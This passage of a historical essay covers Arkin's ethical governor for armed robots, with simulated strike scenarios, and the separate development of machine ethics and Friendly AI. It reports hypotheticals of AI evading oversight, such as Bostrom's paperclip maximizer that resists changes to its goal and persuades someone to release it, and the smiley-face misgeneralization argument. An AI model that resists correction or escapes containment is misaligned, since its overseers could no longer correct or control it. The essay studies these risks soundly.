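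To check for collateral damage, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It searches for positions from which the robot could release that weapon, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and picks the one with the least expected harm to people and buildings. If the harm is still too great, or no position is lawful, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire. The limit on collateral damage depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows none, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount.

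Arkin and his colleagues tested the rule on a simulated unmanned aircraft carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it may attack, and the control system proposes to attack them. Attacking targets near a cultural landmark is prohibited, and a cemetery counts as one, so the governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations.

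Their other scenario uses the whole rule. The aircraft has identified a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The military importance is 2. The governor works through the case like this:

1. The conditions on authority and identification hold.
2. None of the prohibitions applies to attacking the convoy.
3. One obligation applies: the rules of engagement require the aircraft to attack enemy convoys.
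4. The governor tries the bomb first, because it has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20% for a missile.
5. It rejects a release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because the laws of war forbid that. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, since that would be too much harm for a target of this importance.
6. It finds a position that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The expected harm is low enough for level 2, so it permits the attack.

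The governor applied its rules correctly, but the moral judgement about the taxi came from the people who decided how much harm each level would allow. Arkin and his colleagues described those limits as purely hypothetical. In their figures, a bomb can hurt noncombatants within 2,000 feet and a missile only within 20 feet. A missile would probably have spared the taxi, but the governor would have evaluated one only if it had found no acceptable way to drop the bomb. The designers had decided in advance that the bomb's better chance of destroying the convoy justified the extra danger, the sort of judgement that the laws of war leave to a commander.

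### From design to simulation

By the end of 2008, Arkin had published the reasoning, the formal rules and a set of test scenarios. He had presented the design in three parts at conferences that year, including one on artificial general intelligence. Reports on the prototypes followed in 2009. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) described a prototype of the responsibility advisor, and Arkin's laboratory demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions.

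Arkin told the Army that he had completed all the project's goals. That claim is fair for the design, but the demonstration left out the hardest part of the problem by assuming that the aircraft had already identified its targets correctly. The figures for its weapons were invented, and the control system was set to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The two scenarios therefore show that a program can apply prohibitions and obligations in the right order once it has the facts, but not that a robot could establish those facts in a real war or behave better than a soldier.

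### What people thought of armed robots

For the other half of the project, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) ran an online survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of the 517 responses, 430 were complete enough to use. Among these respondents, 234 had experience of robotics research, 127 of the military and 69 of policymaking, while 116 had none of these and counted as the general public. The groups add up to more than 430 because some people belonged to more than one. For instance, 27% of the roboticists also had military experience.

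Moshkina and Arkin asked respondents whether, in each of six military roles, they would accept a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions about lethal force. On average across the roles, 85% accepted the soldier, 73% the controlled robot and 51% the autonomous robot. For reconnaissance, 85% accepted the autonomous robot, but only 30% did for crowd control, where it would be more likely to use force against civilians. Asked about taking human life in open warfare or covert operations, 56% found an autonomous robot unacceptable.

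Two thirds of respondents also wanted to hold such robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin's governor does something similar when it blocks a proposed attack, although operators can switch off some of its rules.

The sample was far from representative. Moshkina and Arkin recruited people through robotics newsletters, conferences, online groups and press articles, and the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. They also emailed 268 state legislators, of whom only 13 replied. People who disliked the subject may also have dropped out, since 43% of those who left the survey incomplete stopped at the questions about where soldiers and robots might use lethal force. Real acceptance could therefore be lower than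 it was in the survey. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged the sampling problems and limited their statistical analysis to the roboticists, whom they had reached most thoroughly.

Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2008), a separate paper on that group, reports that 67% of the roboticists expected robots to make wars easier to start, a common worry about these weapons. Arkin's hypothesis doesn't address this worry, because it concerns how armies fight and not why they go to war. If robots killed fewer civilians in each war but governments fought more wars, total deaths could still rise.

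### Responsibility, civilians and regulation

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they did. He held that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. If the aircraft made the choice itself, its programmers could not have predicted the attack and its commander could not have controlled it, so Sparrow thought it unfair to blame either. Blaming the machine would be pointless because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

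Arkin's reply is the responsibility advisor, which requires a specific person to accept responsibility before the mission. There is then always someone to hold to account, but Sparrow would ask whether it is fair to blame that person for something they couldn't foresee. His objection is weaker against Arkin's robot than against one that learns its own rules, because an operator can read the governor's rules in advance. It still applies when the robot mistakes a civilian for a soldier and then follows its rules perfectly.

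Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thought such mistakes were unavoidable. He argued that no robot could reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that the law didn't give programmers a usable definition of a civilian. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, for example, defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers make up for this with common sense, which robots lacked.

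Arkin agreed that telling the two apart was essential and listed it among the "daunting problems" still to solve. He argued that sensors would improve and that a robot could hold its fire, or move to get a better view, until it was certain enough. This would help more with seeing people clearly than with understanding what they are doing, since even a perfect image of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he is an insurgent or a farmer guarding his sheep. A robot that waited for certainty in such cases might behave lawfully but seldom fire, and an army might then lower the level of certainty it required.

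Some roboethicists wanted governments to regulate robot weapons as they do nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, but the main nuclear treaty lets five states keep theirs, so this proposal could mean very different rules. Arkin comes closest to a reply when he forecasts that armies will use autonomous robots anyway, because they are expected to be faster, cheaper and more precise. But governments agreed to ban poison gas even though armies saw advantages in it too.

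No such ban covers autonomous weapons, but "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments had agreed to start developing international rules for them. Governments reached the agreement on 21 November 2026 at a UN arms conference in Geneva, after 13 years of discussion. According to the article, experts have two years to draft the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

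## Why did machine ethics and Friendly AI remain separate?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already trying to design well-behaved machines when the first machine ethics symposium took place in 2005. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and named his project Friendly AI. It had the same broad aim as machine ethics, but Yudkowsky was planning for AI that might become far more intelligent than people, while most people in machine ethics were thinking about driverless trains, household robots and medical advisers. This difference is the main reason the two groups had little to do with each other, since a method that suits a medical adviser may not be safe in a superhuman machine.

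### Friendly AI in 2001 and 2004

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers both systems that have only just gained this ability and far more advanced ones. He thought AI might pass the human level quickly because it could improve its own design and add hardware, and because transistors work much faster than neurons.

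He therefore ruled out designs that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they might work well at first but would eventually fail. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

Yudkowsky did not want to give the AI an instruction for every situation. He imagined a planet where two parties argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. It would also pay attention to what its programmers had meant, so that it didn't follow a definition that no longer served their purpose.

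Yudkowsky also considered an objection in which somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replied that everybody who hears this story knows the AI has behaved badly. People make that judgement using something complex in their own minds, and an AI that fully understood it might not need a short definition of friendliness.

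In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a new goal, "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested something similar in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that people who were unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge it after thinking for a very long time.

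Under the 2004 proposal, the AI no longer depends on its programmers' moral views, which may be wrong. But the proposal is very hard to test, because nobody can look up what humanity would want if it were wiser. MedEthEx is easier to test because anyone can compare its answers with those in a medical ethics textbook.

### What each side assumed

In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) set out the assumptions of machine ethics from the point of view of people worried about superhuman AI. They wrote that the field typically dealt with machines that were more autonomous than existing ones but less autonomous than humans, and that would be developed gradually and operate in a society of humans. They accepted that this described the near future well, but objected that the assumptions make the problem much simpler and might not hold for machines at or above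 the human level.

The table compares the two sets of assumptions.

| | Machine ethics | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the machine? | More autonomous than existing machines, but less so than a person | Possibly far more intelligent than any person |
| Can people still correct it? | Yes, and designers can improve it step by step | Designers should assume that nobody can force it to change |
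| What would failure cost? | Harm to the people it deals with, such as patients or passengers | Possibly the future of humanity |

Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that "we're not futurists". They said they didn't know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real, and that they were interested in the small steps arising from existing technology. Yet they predicted that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people, reasoning that humans have always adapted to their technology. This is a weak reason, because people adapted to earlier technologies by changing or abandoning harmful ones, and Yudkowsky was concerned about a machine that could stop them from doing so.

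Wallach thought that the distant future already got too much attention. In a December 2008 talk, later published as Wallach (2010), he read from the last chapter of *Moral Machines*. The passage describes the articles on building moral decision-making into robots as "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the large amount of writing on speculative futures. He acknowledged that some people predicted a technological singularity, a point at which machines would rapidly become more intelligent than humans, but asked how anyone would get there from the technology of the time.

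People in machine ethics usually expected a human to be available to correct a machine. EthEl calls the doctor if a patient keeps ignoring its reminders. Danielson's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Wallach and Allen's remark that engineers often expect a robot in difficulty to "just stop and wait for a human". Bostrom argued that relying on human correction might not work with the first superintelligence, which could block any attempt to interfere with its main goal. He gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists all efforts to change that goal. Even if its designers kept it on an isolated computer, it might persuade somebody to let it out.

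The two fields disagreed about the stakes partly because they treated unlikely events differently. Bostrom thought that superintelligence deserved serious attention even if it was unlikely to arrive soon, because the consequences would be so large. That is a good reason for some people to work on it, but it doesn't show that everyone in machine ethics should have done so, since preventing robots from harming patients is also worthwhile.

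### Yudkowsky and Hibbard on learned values

An argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard in June 2006 shows how much these assumptions affect a machine's design. Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should love all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them.

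In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the proposal with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days.

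Hibbard objected, and Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re*, an email to several mailing lists, answered his three points:

- Hibbard said that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was common to machines that learn from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not described any method that avoided it.
- Hibbard said that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so molecular smiley faces wouldn't fool it. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome is foolish only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. The machine would be following its values correctly.
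- Hibbard said that he had improved the design in 2004. The new machine would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognised would confirm or correct it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference.

The problem can be stated with two functions. Let h(x) be how good people would consider an outcome x, and let v(x) be the value that the machine has learned to give it. Successful training ensures that:

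v(x) = h(x) for every x in T

where T is the set of training examples. It guarantees nothing about outcomes outside T. A weak machine can bring about only outcomes similar to those in T, so v looks correct. A powerful machine can choose from a much larger set, and it chooses the outcome with the highest v, even if h is very low there.

In Yudkowsky's example, the machine at first cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count as happy people. Once it can make them, people's frowns come too late to correct it, because the vast number of smiley faces outweighs them.

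Yudkowsky was right about the second point, since a machine can identify exactly what people meant without having the goal of doing it. He admitted that he had made the same mistake for some years, judging how stupid a machine was by how far it departed from his own goals. He also accepted that *Creating Friendly AI* was a fair example of what not to do, and said that he had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards".

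He dismissed the third point too quickly. A machine that keeps learning from people could make one smiley face and learn from them that it doesn't count. But this works only while people can still correct the machine. If it ever classified the smiley faces as humans, their apparent agreement would confirm the mistake. Neither man had a working system to test, so Yudkowsky's argument shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how likely it is.

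### Does the argument apply to a medical adviser?

This argument has little force against MedEthEx. The program's scale allows only 18 cases, so an ethicist can check its answer to each one. It only gives advice, and it cannot gain new powers or create new cases.

The difficulty arises earlier, when somebody describes a real patient with three scores. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic for a disease he is likely to pass on to his children. The scores cover his autonomy and the harm and benefit to him, but not the danger to his children, so MedEthEx would give the same answer as for a patient whose disease threatens nobody else. A health worker would probably notice the problem, but a robot acting by itself might not. The Andersons hoped that principles learned in this way would eventually guide robots in situations their programmers hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason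 to doubt that, even for robots much less intelligent than people.

In *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, Rzepka and Araki (2005) gave a partial answer. They suggested that their household robot, which would learn from the web, could ignore options that people seldom write about. They found about 41 times as much on the web about what to do after cutting a finger as about what to do when ruling the world. This filter might keep a simple robot to familiar behaviour, but it would protect less against a machine that was good at planning, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of ordinary steps.

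### Hibbard's rejected paper

Hibbard had also tried to get machine ethicists to discuss superhuman machines. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which he submitted to the AAAI symposium, argued that such machines should serve everyone's long-term satisfaction with life and give priority to the least happy. He realised that a machine with these values might kill people who could never be happy, so he suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy. This would remove a danger he had foreseen, but Yudkowsky worried about dangers that designers don't foresee.

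Much of the paper is about politics. Hibbard wanted a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, like the movements for consumer safety and the control of nuclear weapons. He opposed a ban because secret projects might evade it, and thought regulated superintelligent machines could help detect such projects. He recognised that the public might not have time to agree on a policy if machines improved very quickly.

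The organisers rejected Hibbard's paper and offered him a poster instead. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he blamed poor reviewing and complained about the symposium's contents. He wrote that every paper about implementing machine ethics used logic, except Marcello Guarini's paper on neural networks.

That was an exaggeration. AAAI lists Rzepka and Araki's statistical project, which judged things by counting how often people on the web said they liked, loved, disliked or hated them. It also lists the Utilibot, a robot designed on utilitarian principles in Cloos's *The Utilibot Project* (2005). It would estimate the probable effects of its actions on a person's health and choose the action with the best expected result. Before mopping the kitchen, for example, it would work out when its owner was least likely to walk across the wet floor. If the owner's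 vital signs and symptoms suggested a heart attack, it would call the emergency services and provide an aspirin. Cloos planned to do this with Bayesian networks, which update probabilities as evidence arrives, and a Markov decision process, a method of planning when the results of actions are uncertain. The Andersons' program Jeremy, which adds up pleasure, didn't depend on logic either.

Hibbard's better, underlying objection was that an intelligent machine learns its own model of the world from experience, and that this model may override ethical rules written in logic. He concluded that ethics should be part of the rewards from which the machine learns. The Utilibot comes close to this idea because it would act to maximise human well-being, but Cloos planned to tell it which outcomes were good for people, such as avoiding burns and falls.

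Hibbard also complained that the symposium lacked serious discussion of how intelligent machines would affect society, for example by causing nearly total unemployment. Selmer Bringsjord's paper discussed Bill Joy's warnings, but only to argue against them. According to Hibbard, the organisers had turned down at least one other paper on these questions, by a well-known writer on AI ethics. This suggests that superhuman AI was not a priority for them, but it doesn't show that they wanted to exclude the subject, since they were willing to give Hibbard a poster.

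### Contacts between the two groups

Machine ethics and Friendly AI did have some links. Bostrom's 2003 paper, which cited Yudkowsky and recommended friendliness as a superintelligence's main goal, appeared in a volume co-edited by Iva Smit, who later wrote about machine ethics with Allen and Wallach. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach*, Wallach recalled that Bostrom had also helped to start the Yale working group on technology and ethics that Wallach later chaired.

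J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Ethics for Machines* in 2000, also linked the two fields. Veruggio quoted him when introducing roboethics, and Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI* dealt with both machine consciences and AI more intelligent than people. Wallach spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. In 2008 Arkin presented part of his design for military robots at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence. One of its organisers was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out.

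People in each group therefore had opportunities to learn about the other's work, but they mostly had no reason to use it. A designer of pill reminders did not need a theory of stable goals in self-improving machines, and Yudkowsky had little use for a principle that covered 18 medical cases.

### How each side explained the gap

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, reviewed *Moral Machines* in December 2009 and criticised it from the Friendly AI side. He considered it a mostly accurate survey but "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI". For example, the book mentions an argument that any AI would value humans because their diverse ideas would help it explore new possibilities. McCluskey asked what would stop the AI from altering people's minds to make them more diverse.

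McCluskey wrote that Wallach and Allen also wondered whether the advocates of Friendly AI were trying to calm fears about AI. In his experience, the advocates were trying to make AI researchers more afraid. If he described the book correctly, Wallach and Allen had misunderstood their purpose. The organisers of the 2005 symposium had given calming the public as one of the reasons for their own field.

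The neglect was mutual. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute wrote that Friendly AI researchers did not regularly cite the machine ethics literature, and gave as an example a paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. *AI risk bibliography draft* likewise left out most work on machine ethics unless it discussed AI as a danger to humanity's existence.

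A reader of Muehlhauser's draft suggested that the two fields remained separate because people in machine ethics mostly wanted to attach an ethical module to a finished AI, whereas Friendly AI researchers wanted ethics to be part of the AI itself. This fits Arkin's ethical governor, which blocks actions that another part of the robot proposes, but not the Utilibot, whose ethical calculations determine which actions it chooses.

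One exception to the lack of citation was *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009). It took up a problem that Wallach, Allen and Smit had raised the year before: theories that judge actions by their consequences differ so much that a designer must choose between them. Shulman and colleagues also concluded that machine ethics needed to draw on moral psychology, which Wallach and Allen had already begun to do in their book.

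Allen and Wallach replied to criticism like McCluskey's in a 2012 chapter. They explained that two separate groups had formed because people disagreed about how sophisticated AI would become over the next twenty to fifty years. They agreed that a way to keep an advanced AI's goals stable would be valuable for artificial moral agents, but doubted whether anyone would find one, and asked what other advances would have to come first. They added that some newer projects could lead to collaboration, which they encouraged.

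This reply was fair about the value of Yudkowsky's project but did not address his argument about timing. If designers must solve the problem before a machine becomes too powerful to correct, they can't wait until it exists to start. Allen and Wallach's doubts were also reasonable, because researchers who start very early may solve the problem for a kind of machine that nobody ever builds.

Collaboration took longer than they had hoped. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that he and James Moor were the only people active in machine ethics at the institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico. There he first heard the term "value alignment", a later name for much of what Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI. Most of the people using it, he found, had little or no idea that machine ethics existed. The institute then gave him a grant for three annual workshops, which he chaired with the computer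 scientists Bart Selman and Stuart Russell. He said the meetings showed that the AI researchers knew very little about ethics and that the ethicists didn't always understand the technical problems in AI.
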